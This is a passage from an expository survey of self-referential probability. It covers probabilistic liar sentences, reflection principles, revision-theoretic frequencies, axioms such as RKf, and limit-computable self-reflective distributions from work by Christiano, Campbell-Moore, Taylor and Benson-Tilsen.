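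The paper's remedy, which follows a strategy that Johannes Stern developed for necessity, is to put a truth predicate in the first half of the principle. Let A be the sentence P('φ') ≥ r. The new principle has two parts:

- True('A') → P('A') = 1
- True('¬A') → P('¬A') = 1

For sentences about the colour of the ball, this requires the same as before. For W it requires nothing, because neither A nor ¬A counts as true. Both parts hold in every structure where the agent is certain of her own weights. Conversely, Campbell-Moore proves that if an arrangement of weights guarantees both parts whatever the ordinary facts, then the agent is introspective in this sense. This is good evidence that the new principle expresses what people meant by introspection.

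But it also leaves the agent unable to describe her own position. We can say that W has no exact probability for her, but she cannot be certain of this, because that claim is itself undecided within the construction. Tarski's hierarchy returns here in a weaker form, since only an outsider can state this fact about the agent.

### Sets of probability functions

Campbell-Moore also describes a version in which "W or not W" keeps probability 1. It represents the agent's beliefs by a set of coherent functions instead of a single one. In a structure with only one world, if we interpret P by a function that gives W less than 0.3, W is true, and the agent's weights then give it probability 1. If we start from a function that gives W 0.3 or more, W is false and gets probability 0. No single function leads back to itself. But a set containing one function that gives W probability 1 and another that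 gives it 0 is stable, because each function leads to the other.

This is an unusual argument for *imprecise probabilities*, which philosophers more often defend by pointing to vague evidence or the limits of human psychology. The method also covers truth-tellers. For example, suppose a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at least 1/2. The stable sets of values are {0}, {1} and {0, 1}.

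Imprecision also spreads from one person to another. Suppose that Ann's set of credences in heads is {0.1, 0.9}, and that Owen knows this. The claim that Ann's credence in heads is below 1/2 is true for 0.1 and false for 0.9, so Owen's set of credences in that claim is {0, 1}, even if he has no other doubts.

Campbell-Moore records a difficulty raised by Jack Spencer but does not resolve it. If the agent's state of mind is the whole set, an introspective agent should be able to recognise that it is. The language would then need sentences about sets of credences, and one of these could be a new liar sentence. The proposal solves the problem only for a language in which the agent cannot fully describe her beliefs.

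### Probability as frequency

The *revision theory of truth*, which goes back to Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta, starts with a guess about which sentences are true, uses the guess to calculate a truth value for every sentence, and takes the result as the next guess. The liar sentence L is true at one stage, false at the next, and keeps alternating. Hannes Leitgeb proposed that a sentence's probability is how often it is true along the sequence, so L gets probability 1/2. Campbell-Moore extended the idea from finite to infinite stages, and she, Leon Horsten and Leitgeb developed it further in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*.

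The frequencies give a weakened form of the T-sentences, which Leitgeb calls the *Probabilistic Convention T*:

P(True('φ')) = P(φ).

The convention holds because "φ is true" holds at a stage exactly if φ held at the stage before. Over any number of stages, the two counts differ by at most one, so the long-run frequencies are equal. For L, the convention requires P(L) to equal P(True('L')), which is 1 − P(L), so both are 1/2. The T-sentence for L, which claims that L and "L is true" are equivalent, still has probability 0 because the two have opposite truth values at every stage.

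The method also works when the language contains P. At each stage, let P('φ') be the fraction of earlier stages at which φ was true, and let it be 0 at the start. W then behaves as follows:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P('W') | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| Is W true? | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Whenever the fraction is below 0.3, W is true and the fraction rises. Otherwise, W is false and the fraction falls. So the fraction converges to 0.3, the value that the outer reflection principle requires.

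The limiting frequencies satisfy the outer reflection principle for every sentence whose frequency converges. Suppose the fraction for a sentence φ converges to a number strictly between a and b. From some stage on, the fraction always lies between a and b, so the sentence a < P('φ') < b is true at every later stage and its own frequency converges to 1.

They also reproduce the infinitesimal errors. The sentence G, "You are not certain of this sentence", is true at stage 0 and false at stage 1, when the fraction is 1. After that the fraction is always below 1, so G is true at every later stage. In the limit, P(G) is 1, but P('G') < 1 also has probability 1. The infinitesimal gap between P('G') and 1 reflects a single failure among ever more stages. This makes precise the idea that infinitesimals record how a series of approximations behaves. The example also shows why countable additivity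 fails for these frequencies, as it does for Christiano's function. For each n, P('G') ≤ 1 − 1/n is true at only finitely many stages, but at every stage except stage 1 it is true for some n.

The revision approach keeps classical logic and coherent probabilities, but no final stage gives P its correct interpretation. If the first infinite stage gives P('G') its limiting value of 1, G is false there and the process continues. Campbell-Moore also proves that there are infinitely many choices at such stages. These frequencies are not a person's credences. "Toss 1 lands heads" is either true at every stage or false at every stage, so its probability is 1 or 0. To model credences, Campbell-Moore runs the revision process on a probabilistic modal structure instead. The coin can then have probability 1/2, but in a structure with one world, P('W') switches between 0 and 1 forever.

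### What a theory can assert about its own certainty

The remaining approach does not construct a probability function at all. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* asks which general laws about P one can consistently assert. Its basic theory is RKf, short for "Reflexive Kolmogorov Finite", after Andrei Kolmogorov's axioms for probability. RKf contains arithmetic, a theory of the rational numbers, and the following:

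- P assigns each sentence exactly one number from 0 to 1.
- If φ does not contain P, then P('φ') = 1 exactly if φ.
- P('¬φ') = 1 − P('φ').
- P('φ or ψ') = P('φ') + P('ψ') − P('φ and ψ'), and "φ or ψ" is at least as probable as each of its parts.
- Necessitation: once the theory has proved φ, one may add P('φ') = 1.

RKf belongs with the Friedman–Sheard theories of truth, since it has Necessitation but not Factivity. It is consistent, and all its theorems can be true of the ordinary numbers. But it cannot accommodate the principle that certainty is certain of itself, which says that if P('φ') = 1, then P('P('φ') = 1') = 1. To see why, let C be the sentence P('G') = 1:

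1. G ↔ ¬C, by the diagonal lemma.
2. P('C → ¬G') = 1, from line 1 by Necessitation.
3. If P('C') = 1, then P('¬G') = 1, from line 2 by the laws of probability.
4. If C, then P('C') = 1, by the principle.
5. If C, then P('¬G') = 1, from lines 3 and 4.
6. ¬C, because G and ¬G cannot both have probability 1.
7. G, from lines 1 and 6.
8. C, from line 7 by Necessitation. This contradicts line 6.

Necessitation matters in line 8 because line 7 depends on the principle. The paper points out that the proof does not rule out a model of RKf in which, whenever an agent is certain of something, she also happens to be certain that she is certain of it. For example, an agent could give both G and C a probability of 1/2. The principle would not constrain her here, because she is certain of neither. The proof does rule out making the principle a law that the agent herself is certain of.

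Adding a principle of certainty about one's uncertainty also leads to a contradiction. The principle is that if P('φ') < 1, then the agent is certain that P('φ') < 1. Here C is the sentence P('G') = 1, and G is equivalent to ¬C. If C is false, then ¬C has probability 1 by the new principle. The equivalent sentence G then has probability 1 too, so C is true. This proves C. By Necessitation, C has probability 1, so G has probability 0, which makes C false.

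However, one can consistently add the converse of the first principle, which says that if you are certain that you are certain of φ, then you are certain of φ. Because of G, RKf is also inconsistent with Miller's principle, and so with van Fraassen's Reflection for an agent whose credences don't change from day to day.

A stronger theory, RKσ, adds countable additivity. It is consistent, but McGee's argument about Z can now be carried out inside the theory. RKσ proves Z, so repeated use of Necessitation yields C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, although Z implies that one of them is false. The paper calls this ω-inconsistency almost as bad as a contradiction and recommends RKf instead.

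The paper leaves open what a theory of the Kripke–Feferman kind would look like if P were its only new symbol. Campbell-Moore's axioms for her Kripkean semantics are of that kind, but they also use a truth predicate. For instance, "It is not the case that P('φ') ≥ r" is true exactly if P('φ') < r. In her system, this condition is stronger than P('φ') ≥ r merely failing to hold, because φ may have only a range of probabilities. *How to express self-referential probability* proves that the axioms capture the semantics completely if one adds a rule that infers "every number has property A" from the infinitely many premises "0 has A", "1 has A" and so on.

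RKf does not determine a probability for W. The paper shows that one can interpret the theory so that every probability is 1 or 0, using a revision sequence in which 1 stands for "true". W alternates in that sequence, so either value is allowed. If P(W) is 0, W is true and the agent is certain that it is false. RKf allows this because its laws do not require an agent's beliefs about her own probabilities to be accurate.

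### One liar in six systems

None of the coherent agents in the table below knows the exact value of P('W'). Depending on the system, the agent is very slightly uncertain about the value, makes no claim about it, or is wrong about it.

| System | Probability of W | Is P coherent? | What the agent believes about P('W') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer reflection principle | 0.3 | yes | It is as close to 0.3 as any fraction can express, but perhaps slightly below |
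| Caie's accuracy rule | 0.3, with 1 for not-W | no | It is not below 0.3, which is correct |
| Kripkean ranges | from 0 to 1 | no, since "W or not W" also ranges from 0 to 1 | Nothing definite |
| Sets of functions, one world | {0, 1} | yes, for each function | Each function is certain of something false about itself and true of the other |
| Revision by frequency, in the limit | 0.3 | yes | The same as under the outer reflection principle |
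| RKf | not determined; 0 and 1 are both possible | yes | Possibly something false |

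## Can a self-referring probability function be defined or computed?

Of the systems in the table, Christiano's comes closest to a reasoner with ordinary probabilities and ordinary logic, but his proof shows that a suitable function exists without identifying it. MIRI announced the theorem as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and as what seemed to be the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. The LessWrong reader who had objected that the draft never showed P to be definable also suspected that it used a *metalanguage* (a richer language like those in Tarski's hierarchy) without anyone noticing.

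Part of this suspicion came from the misprint, which limited the outer reflection principle to the original language. The reader also questioned the draft's refutation of the exact requirement, because the refutation uses the sentence G, which contains P and so may not belong to the original language. Both doubts disappear when the principle covers the extended language, as it does in the proof, because the sentences about P are then in the same language as the sentences to which P assigns probabilities.

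The rest of the objection stood, because no formula of the extended language specifies which function the symbol P stands for. Suppose a formula F describes the probabilities a machine eventually arrives at, and the machine gives H(1) a probability of 0.8. The outer reflection principle requires the reasoner to be certain that P('H(1)') lies between 0.79 and 0.81. But it does not require the reasoner to be certain that the probability F describes for H(1) lies in that range, even if the reasoner is that machine.

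A definition alone would not solve this problem. The functions that satisfy the principle form a closed set, so we can take those that give the first sentence the lowest probability, then those among them that give the second sentence the lowest probability, and so on. Set theory can express this definition of a single function, but the function's beliefs about itself still concern the symbol and not the definition. Christiano therefore asked whether some formula F defines a coherent function P that satisfies the principle for F itself. If F('φ') is the number that F assigns to φ, the requirement is

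if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < F('φ') < b) = 1.

The language then needs no symbol for P. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat (2015) found such a formula and described it in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*.

### Why no program can compute it

If a coherent probability function gives the axioms of PA probability 1, no program can take any sentence and margin of error and print the sentence's probability to within that margin. This is true even if we place no requirements on the function's beliefs about itself. So F cannot describe such a program, though ideally it would.

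Suppose a program could approximate P(φ) to within any given margin. Let S be the program that runs it on φ with a margin of 1/4, then prints "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. S always halts. If PA proves φ, then P(φ) is 1, the result is at least 3/4, and S prints "yes". If PA refutes φ, then P(φ) is 0, the result is at most 1/4, and S prints "no". If PA does neither, S could print either answer.

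Arithmetic can describe what S does, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "S prints 'no' for D".

- If S prints "no" for D, PA can verify this finite computation and so proves D. S should have printed "yes".
- If S prints "yes" for D, PA can verify that too, and so proves that S does not print "no". PA therefore refutes D, and S should have printed "no".

So S cannot exist. Logicians call the provable and refutable sentences *computably inseparable*. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) credits this result to Raymond Smullyan.

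This proof uses very little of the coherence requirements. One reader of the 2013 announcement asked whether P could be computable if the reasoner only had to be nearly certain about its own probabilities. Another replied that the difficulty comes from the theorems of the base theory. No computable function gives every theorem of PA a value above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a value below 1/2.

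Imamura shows that letting the program answer "I don't know" does not help if it must still give the right answer for every provable or refutable sentence. A program that searches for a proof of φ and a proof of its negation at the same time will get all of these sentences right, but it will run forever on any sentence that PA leaves open. Some theories avoid the problem, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. A program can decide every sentence of that theory, so a coherent function for it is computable. But the theory is too weak to carry out the substitution behind the diagonal lemma.

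### Truth, provability and the limit

A formula can define functions that no program computes, so the next question is whether any formula defines a coherent function. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* approaches this question from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a learning machine could use. The paper shows how much depends on assuming *Gaifman's condition*, which is countable additivity applied to "some number has property A". The condition requires the probability of this sentence to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "some number from 0 to n has A".

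Consider Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. PA can prove or refute the claim for each even number. If the conjecture is true, a coherent function therefore gives probability 0 to a counterexample among the first n numbers, for every n. By Gaifman's condition, the probability that any counterexample exists is then also 0, so the conjecture has probability 1, even if PA cannot prove it. If the conjecture is false, PA can refute it by calculation, so its probability is 0. The paper extends this argument step by step to sentences that switch more often between "for all" and "there is". Every true arithmetical sentence gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0, so by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula can define the function.

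Gaifman's condition also holds if probabilities come from weights on models that contain only the ordinary numbers, a natural assumption made in the framework of Gaifman and Snir. It holds too if one treats the world as an endless list of individuals, so that "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on.

Coherence in Christiano's sense requires less, because it requires probability 1 only for what a theory proves, and the models may contain nonstandard numbers. With provability in place of truth, the paper does give a definable function. The construction goes through a list of all sentences, as in the random construction of a completion, but adds each one unless PA and the sentences already added refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The function that gives probability 1 to sentences in the resulting completion and 0 to all others is coherent.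 It is also possible to build two completions, one starting with H(1) and the other with its negation, and mix their functions with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The mixture gives H(1) probability 0.6 and can learn from evidence by conditionalising.

These functions are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can print, for each sentence, a series of guesses that converges to that sentence's probability. On day n, the program accepts each sentence on the list unless one of the first n proofs refutes it from PA and the accepted sentences earlier on the list. The program changes its verdict on the first sentence at most once. After that verdict has settled, it changes its verdict on the second sentence at most once more, and so on down the list. Every verdict therefore settles eventually, but nobody can know on a given day that no more refutations will come.

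*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* describes such a function as being as useless to finite beings as one that arithmetic cannot define. Statisticians also rely on limit results, but they usually know how fast their errors shrink. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) makes the similar complaint that a program can be coherent in the limit even if it prints arbitrary probabilities for the result of a computation until it has run that computation. Logical inductors are also coherent only in the limit, but they have to meet stricter conditions along the way.

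The 2026 paper proves that, for any coherent function P, no program can produce guesses that never exceed P(φ) and rise towards it. Since P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1, such guesses for ¬φ would also give upper bounds for φ. We could then compute P by waiting until the upper and lower bounds were close together, which is impossible for a coherent P.

### A formula that does what its theory rules out

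The functions in the 2026 paper need not assign accurate probabilities to statements about themselves. To require this accuracy, Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat return to Christiano's fixed-point proof. For each candidate Q, the proof needs a coherent function that assigns probability 1 to every claim a < F('φ') < b for which a < Q(φ) < b. This was easy when P was a new symbol, because the base theory T had no axioms about it. But F is written in T's existing vocabulary, so T may prove things about F. Suppose T proved that F('H(1)') is 0.5. Then no coherent function that assigns probability 1 to T could also assign probability 1 to the claim that F('H(1)') lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the proof would fail for any Q that gives H(1) a probability of 0.8.

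They therefore choose F so that T cannot rule out anything F might do. Let a *behaviour* be a finite list of claims like "F('φ₁') is between 0.2 and 0.3, and F('φ₂') is between 0.8 and 0.9". The definition of F has two steps:

1. Search the proofs of T for one that F does not have some behaviour. If there is such a proof, take the first one and do exactly what it rules out, by choosing a number from each interval on the list and giving every other sentence 0.
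2. If there is no such proof, assign probabilities according to a coherent function that accepts T and satisfies the outer reflection principle for F. If there are several, use the lowest, in the sense explained above.

The definition mentions F itself, which a version of the diagonal lemma allows.

If T is consistent, F never uses the first step, so it doesn't matter that the behaviour copied there may be incoherent. Suppose that T did prove that F lacks some behaviour. The search would then find a first such proof, about a behaviour B, and F would have B. Since the search up to that point is a finite calculation, T could prove its result, and so prove that F has B. But the proof the search found is a proof in T that F does not have B, so T would be inconsistent.

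A consistent T is therefore consistent with every behaviour. For any Q, a contradiction between T and the claims that F describes Q would involve only finitely many of those claims. Together they would amount to a behaviour, which T is consistent with, so there is no contradiction. T therefore has a completion that contains all the claims, and the function that gives probability 1 to the completion's members is the one required for Q in the fixed-point proof. The rest of Christiano's proof carries over, so the function required in the second step exists.

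Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat compare the first step to the *chicken step* in some work on decision theory. An agent that uses the chicken step takes an action as soon as it proves that it will not take that action. If the agent's proofs are sound, it never finds such a proof.

### Making the function limit-computable

This version of F relies on set theory, because the second step compares all the functions that meet the requirement. Another version needs only a *halting oracle*, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. Any function that a program can compute with this device is limit-computable, because an ordinary program can start with the answer "never halts" for each computation and revise its output if the computation halts.

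For the first step, we ask the oracle whether the search for a proof ever halts. For the second, we introduce a temporary symbol p, with axioms requiring p to be coherent, accept T and satisfy the outer reflection principle for F. These axioms are consistent because a function satisfying them exists. We then build their completion one sentence at a time, asking the oracle whether each new sentence is consistent with those already added. To find P(φ), we use the completion to look up which narrow intervals contain p(φ).

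The completion may make p(φ) infinitesimal, in which case no ordinary number lies in all these intervals. The construction therefore widens each interval slightly, so that they shrink to the standard part of p(φ). If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does p(φ), and by the axioms the completion contains the statement that p assigns probability 1 to a < F('φ') < b. P therefore assigns it probability 1 too, as the outer reflection principle requires.

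This answers the rest of the reader's objection. P is now defined in the same language whose sentences it assigns probabilities to, and it assigns probability 1 to the correct interval claims about P under that definition. No coherent function over arithmetic is computable, so a limit-computable one is roughly the best one could hope for.

### The price of unpredictability

The first step also protects incoherent behaviours, so T cannot even prove that F gives 0 = 0 a probability above 0.3. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat admit that this makes their function less useful for its main purpose, letting an agent reason within T about its own probabilities. They suggest that T might prove more if the first step left out certain behaviours, but they do not work this out.

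P assigns probability 1 to many true statements about F that T cannot prove, such as the statement that F('0 = 0') lies between 0.99 and 1.01. But it also assigns probability 1 to some false ones. Let G now be equivalent to F('G') < 1. As before, P(G) must be 1, so F('G') is 1 and G is false. When P was a new symbol, such errors did not have to affect ordinary arithmetic. In the limit-computable version, F is an arithmetical formula, so G is a sentence of ordinary arithmetic and the reasoner is certain of something false about numbers.

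This error also explains why the result does not conflict with *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. The probabilities P assigns to statements about F('G') are ω-inconsistent, as were those it assigned to statements about P('G'). P therefore violates Gaifman's condition, and without that condition Tarski's theorem does not rule out a definition of P.

If T is strong enough to carry out the existence proof, P also gives probability 1 to the false claim that T is inconsistent. T then proves that if T is consistent, F defines a coherent function that satisfies the outer reflection principle. T also proves that any such function gives G probability 1, which would make G false. Because P gives probability 1 to G and to everything T proves, it must give probability 0 to the consistency of T.

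Christiano was not worried that T proves so little about F. He replied that an agent could condition on observations of itself, as long as its probabilities do not "dogmatically believe falsehoods" about themselves. This seems right for individual probabilities, because an agent that sees what probability it gives to rain does not also need a proof in T. In the limit, the outer reflection principle already makes it certain of that probability to within any margin. But P does hold some falsehoods dogmatically, since conditioning on an observation with positive probability cannot lower its probability for G or raise its probability that T is consistent. Christiano thought the next step was to find a function that gives its own reflection principle a probability above 0, and that this would require a weaker principle.

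## Can a reasoner know that its beliefs about itself are accurate?

A person with perfect pitch can name every note correctly and still doubt that she has perfect pitch. Similarly, a reasoner that satisfies the outer reflection principle is right about each of its probabilities to within any margin, but it need not believe that it is right about them in general. That general belief would be a belief in the inner reflection principle, which says that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

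if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1.

The outer principle is a condition on the function P. The inner principle is a single sentence of the extended language, so P must assign it a probability, and it covers all sentences through their codes. According to *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, the 2013 draft already showed that a function satisfying the outer principle cannot assign probability 1 to its own accuracy. The draft left open whether some weaker principle could both be true of P and be assigned probability 1 by P.

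A probability well below 1 would still be useful. Suppose that a reasoner gave the inner principle a probability of 0.01 and could run independent tests that it would always pass if the principle held and pass half the time otherwise. Each success would double the odds, starting from 1:99, and after seven successes the principle would be more likely true than false. The reasoner could also condition on the principle directly, much as a mathematician who trusts PA adds the soundness schema that PA cannot prove. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, worked with Christiano and Benya Fallenstein on a logic that was meant to gain reflective power by repeatedly conditioning in this way, which required only a starting probability above 0.

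### Why the probability is zero

Taylor proved that the plan fails. Let Acc, short for "accurate", be the conjunction of two claims about the function that the symbol P describes. One is that the function is coherent and gives probability 1 to every theorem of T. The other is the inner reflection principle. No coherent function that gives T probability 1 and satisfies the outer principle can give Acc a positive probability. The sentence G, "You are not certain of this sentence", is enough to prove it:

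1. T proves G ↔ P('G') < 1, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Suppose that Acc holds and that P('G') < 1. By the inner principle, the sentence P('G') < 1 has probability 1.
3. By line 1 and the coherence claim in Acc, G has the same probability as that sentence, so P('G') = 1. This contradicts the supposition that P('G') < 1.
4. T can carry out the argument in lines 2 and 3, so it proves that if Acc holds, then P('G') = 1 and G is false.
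5. P(G) = 1, because P satisfies the outer principle, as shown earlier.
6. By lines 4 and 5, P(Acc) is at most P(¬G), which is 0.

If the symbol P stands for the reasoner's actual probability function, Acc is true, because that function is coherent and satisfies the outer principle. The reasoner therefore gives probability 0 to a true description of itself, and conditioning on any observation with positive probability leaves that probability at 0. In this respect it is worse off than PA, which cannot prove its own consistency but does not refute it either.

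The proof uses only one instance of the inner principle, for G and the numbers −1 and 1, so restricting the principle to a short list of sentences would not help if G were on the list.

Avoiding the nonstandard models that such a function requires doesn't rescue Acc, because Taylor's argument needs only finitely many sentences and does not depend on how the weights are spread over completions. According to *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, these models result from the assumption that the weights are countably additive over sets of completions. Without this assumption, all the weight can go to completions in which arithmetic is true of the ordinary numbers and P describes an ordinary function from sentences to numbers. For example, one could draw a number n so that each particular value has probability 0, and let P('G') be 1 − 1/n. G is then true whatever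 n is, and P('G') exceeds 0.99, 0.999 and so on with probability 1.

### Either principle without the other

Taylor also reported two positive results, neither of which had a written proof at the time. Both follow fairly directly from Christiano's fixed-point argument if T has a model that contains the real numbers and whose only natural numbers are the ordinary ones.

A function can satisfy the outer principle and be certain of its own coherence. For each candidate function Q, Christiano's proof needs a model of T in which P('φ') lies in every interval that contains Q(φ). We can get such a model by letting the symbol P stand for Q itself. Q is coherent, so the sentence "P is coherent" is true in this model, and we can add it to T without changing the rest of the proof. The resulting reasoner is also certain that T is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence and no coherent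 function gives every sentence probability 1.

The same treatment does not work for the inner principle. If P stands for Q, the inner principle is true only if Q satisfies the outer principle, and most candidates for Q do not. But the fixed-point theorem requires a suitable response to every candidate, including those that do not satisfy the outer principle.

The second result is that a coherent function can be certain of both its own coherence and the inner principle if it doesn't have to satisfy the outer principle. To construct one, take a function Q that satisfies the outer principle, let the symbol P stand for Q, and define a new reasoner that gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true under this interpretation and 0 to every sentence that is false. The inner principle is among the true sentences, so the new reasoner is certain of it. But its beliefs about P describe Q rather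 than itself. Q gives the probabilistic liar W a probability of 0.3, so the claim that P('W') is below 0.3 is false, and the new reasoner gives W probability 0. Yet it is certain that it gives W probability 0.3, so its confidence in its own accuracy is little evidence that it is accurate.

### Allowing a margin of error

An infinitesimal error causes the trouble with G, so a less exacting inner principle might avoid it. In the discussion of Taylor's result, one reader proposed widening the interval by a fixed amount ε on each side. Another participant relaxed the conclusion as well:

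if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε.

A function that satisfies the outer principle gives probability 1 to each instance of this, however small ε is. Suppose it gave some instance a lower probability. It would then give positive probability to the claim that P('φ') lies between a and b and the wider-interval claim has probability at most 1 − ε. By the converse of the outer principle, P(φ) would lie between a and b inclusive, so it would be strictly inside the wider interval. The reasoner would then be certain of the wider-interval claim, by the outer principle. Applying the principle again, it would be certain that this claim has probability above 1 − ε, which contradicts the supposition.

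The reasoner is therefore certain of the relaxed principle for G, for W and for any other sentence we name. But it may not be certain that the principle holds for all sentences, because these functions can be certain of every instance of a general claim and still reject the claim itself, as they do with the bounds on P('G').

The same participant thought that Christiano had a proof that no function could be certain of the general version for small enough ε, but did not remember the details. A reply sketched the idea, which is to build a liar sentence from a *Lipschitz* function that has no approximate fixed point. A function is Lipschitz if changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than a fixed multiple of that amount. Such functions have no jumps, so for a finite list of probabilities, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that each has a fixed point. For infinitely many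 probabilities, some Lipschitz functions move every list by more than some fixed distance, where the distance between two lists is the largest gap between corresponding entries. If sentences about P implemented such a function, no assignment of probabilities would be accurate about all of them to within a small common margin. Christiano's existence proof avoids this problem because it considers convergence separately for each sentence, with no margin common to them all.

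This is not a published impossibility theorem. The person who replied asked for someone to check the construction and write it up, and warned that it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle than the one proposed. A reader asked whether ε could vary from sentence to sentence, and was told that this might work but that there was no obvious rule for choosing the margins.

### Accuracy on average

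Another way to weaken the principle is to replace probabilities with expectations. On Fallenstein's definition, a formula φ defines a quantity if T proves that exactly one number satisfies φ and that this number lies between certain bounds. Each completion of T gives the quantity a value, and its expectation E[φ] is the average of these values, weighted by P. In the coin example, the number of heads in the first two tosses is 1 or 2, each with probability 0.5, so its expectation is 1.5. If we treat a sentence as a quantity that is 1 when the sentence is true and 0 when it is false, its expectation is its probability. A coherent reasoner's expectations therefore determine its probabilities, and vice versa.

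If the language has a symbol E for the reasoner's own expectations, we can require that

E[E('φ')] = E[φ]

for every quantity φ. For a sentence φ, this says that the average of the values the reasoner thinks P('φ') might have is P(φ). The principle resembles van Fraassen's Reflection as Zollman and Dorst state it, except that here both sides concern the present.

A reasoner that gives H(1) a probability of 0.8 may think it equally likely that this probability is 0.7 or 0.9. The outer principle would forbid such doubts, but this principle allows them because the two errors cancel out. It can also hold for G without infinitesimals. Suppose that P(G) is 0.8, and that the reasoner gives probability 0.8 to P('G') being 0.75 and probability 0.2 to its being 1. G is true in the first case and false in the second, so its probability is 0.8. The average of the possible values is also 0.8 × 0.75 +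 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, as the principle requires. Taylor's argument no longer applies, because a reasoner whose probability for G is below 1 need not be certain that it is below 1.

Averaging also allows the reasoner to hold false beliefs about itself. In the example, it is certain that its probability for G is either 0.75 or 1, when it is actually 0.8. Its estimate of the square of that probability is 0.8 × 0.5625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.65, while the correct value is 0.64. The principle allows this error because it requires only that the reasoner's estimate of its own estimate of the square also be 0.65. The probability of W is also no longer fixed at 0.3. The equation for W alone would allow 0.4, for example, if the reasoner gives P('W') the value 0.1 with probability 0.4 and the value 0.6 with probability 0.6.

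In return, mixtures of acceptable functions are now acceptable. The equal mixture that gave the truth-teller V a probability of 0.5 violates the outer principle, but it satisfies the expectation principle for V because 0.5 is the average of the two values of P('V') to which it gives positive probability.

In his reply to *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Christiano suggested the related property that E[E[f(E)]] should equal E[f(E)] for every continuous function f of the reasoner's expectations. Here, f is continuous if finitely many of these expectations, known accurately enough, determine its value to any desired precision. The square of P('G') is continuous, but the function that is 1 if P('W') is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise is not, because it jumps at 0.3. Christiano wondered what the property would become if E and f were programs. He hoped it would hold for every f that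 can be approximated with some powerful oracle. If the oracle could also run E, he would consider the result promising "as a potential basis for self-trust."

### A reasoner that is certain of its own principle

Christiano also asked whether a reasoner could satisfy the expectation principle and give probability 1 to the statement that it does. In December 2015 Benson-Tilsen gave a proof that it can for a suitable class of quantities. He described the proof as not yet vetted and thanked Eisenstat for finding a significant gap in an earlier version.

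The proof again uses the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem. Let refl be the sentence "E satisfies the expectation principle", and call a reasoner *reflective* if its expectations satisfy the principle. For each candidate F, we look for a reasoner G* whose average beliefs about E match F, meaning that G*[E('φ')] = F[φ] for every φ. A fixed point of this map is reflective.

We cannot require G* to be certain of refl as well. If G* were certain of it, it would expect E('E('φ')') and E('φ') to have the same value. Since its average beliefs about E match F, this would give F[E('φ')] = F[φ], so F would already be reflective. For any F that is not reflective, no such G* would exist, and the theorem would not apply.

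Benson-Tilsen therefore lets the required confidence depend on F. Let d be the distance from F to the nearest reflective candidate, measured so that it is never more than 1. G* must give refl a probability of at least 1 − d. At a fixed point, F and G* are the same, so F is reflective and d is 0. The required confidence is then 1, so the reasoner satisfies the principle and is certain that it does.

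It remains to find a G* for each F that is not reflective. Let H be the nearest reflective candidate. One reasoner, certain that E is H, is also certain of refl. Give it a weight of 1 − d, and give the remaining weight d to another reasoner, certain that E is some function J that makes up the difference:

J[φ] = H[φ] + (F[φ] − H[φ])/d.

Suppose F gives a sentence 0.5, H gives it 0.6, and d is 0.05. Then J gives it 0.6 − 0.1/0.05 = −1.4. The mixture gives a 95% probability to its probability for the sentence being 0.6, and a 5% probability to its being −1.4. The average is 0.57 − 0.07 = 0.5, as required. The mixture also gives refl a probability of at least 0.95.

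No probability can be −1.4, so this works only if the base theory does not rule out such values. Benson-Tilsen builds the theory in stages, starting from a theory such as ZFC with a symbol E for a function that respects sums. Whenever one stage proves that the quantity with code n lies between a and b, the next stage adds that E has a value for it, which may lie outside that interval by up to 2ⁿ times the interval's length. The distance d weights each quantity in proportion to 1/2ⁿ, so J always stays within these limits.

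The strange values are needed only to respond to candidates that are not reflective. The argument also lets the final reasoner be certain of any other statement that is true of every reflective candidate. One such statement is that E is a genuine expectation, with every value inside the proper bounds. Being certain of this is the counterpart of believing in one's own coherence.

The loose limits still restrict what the principle covers. The quantity 1/(2 + P('φ')) lies between 1/3 and 1/2 for any genuine probability, but T cannot prove this if it allows P('φ') to be −2, so the theorem does not cover that quantity. Benson-Tilsen did not know exactly which quantities the theorem covers. It does cover those that depend on E only through quantities from some fixed stage of the construction, as long as they stay within the same bounds for every function that this stage allows.

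The theorem therefore answers a version of the question that the 2013 draft left open. Its principle is true of the reasoner, and the reasoner is certain of it, but the reasoner may still be wrong about every individual probability it considers. It can rely on the principle when it needs an average of its own estimates, but not when it has to bet on whether its probability for W is below 0.3.

The proof does not give a formula for the reasoner's expectations. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* conjectures that the method that worked for the outer principle can also define a function satisfying Fallenstein's principle. Benson-Tilsen thought this should also be possible for his stronger result, but his new base theory makes it harder to ensure that T cannot rule out any of the function's behaviours. Even if the function were defined, it would not be computable, because it is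 still coherent over arithmetic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead presents an algorithm that refines its probabilities over time, including those it assigns to claims about its own probabilities.

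## What can a computable reasoner learn about its own beliefs?

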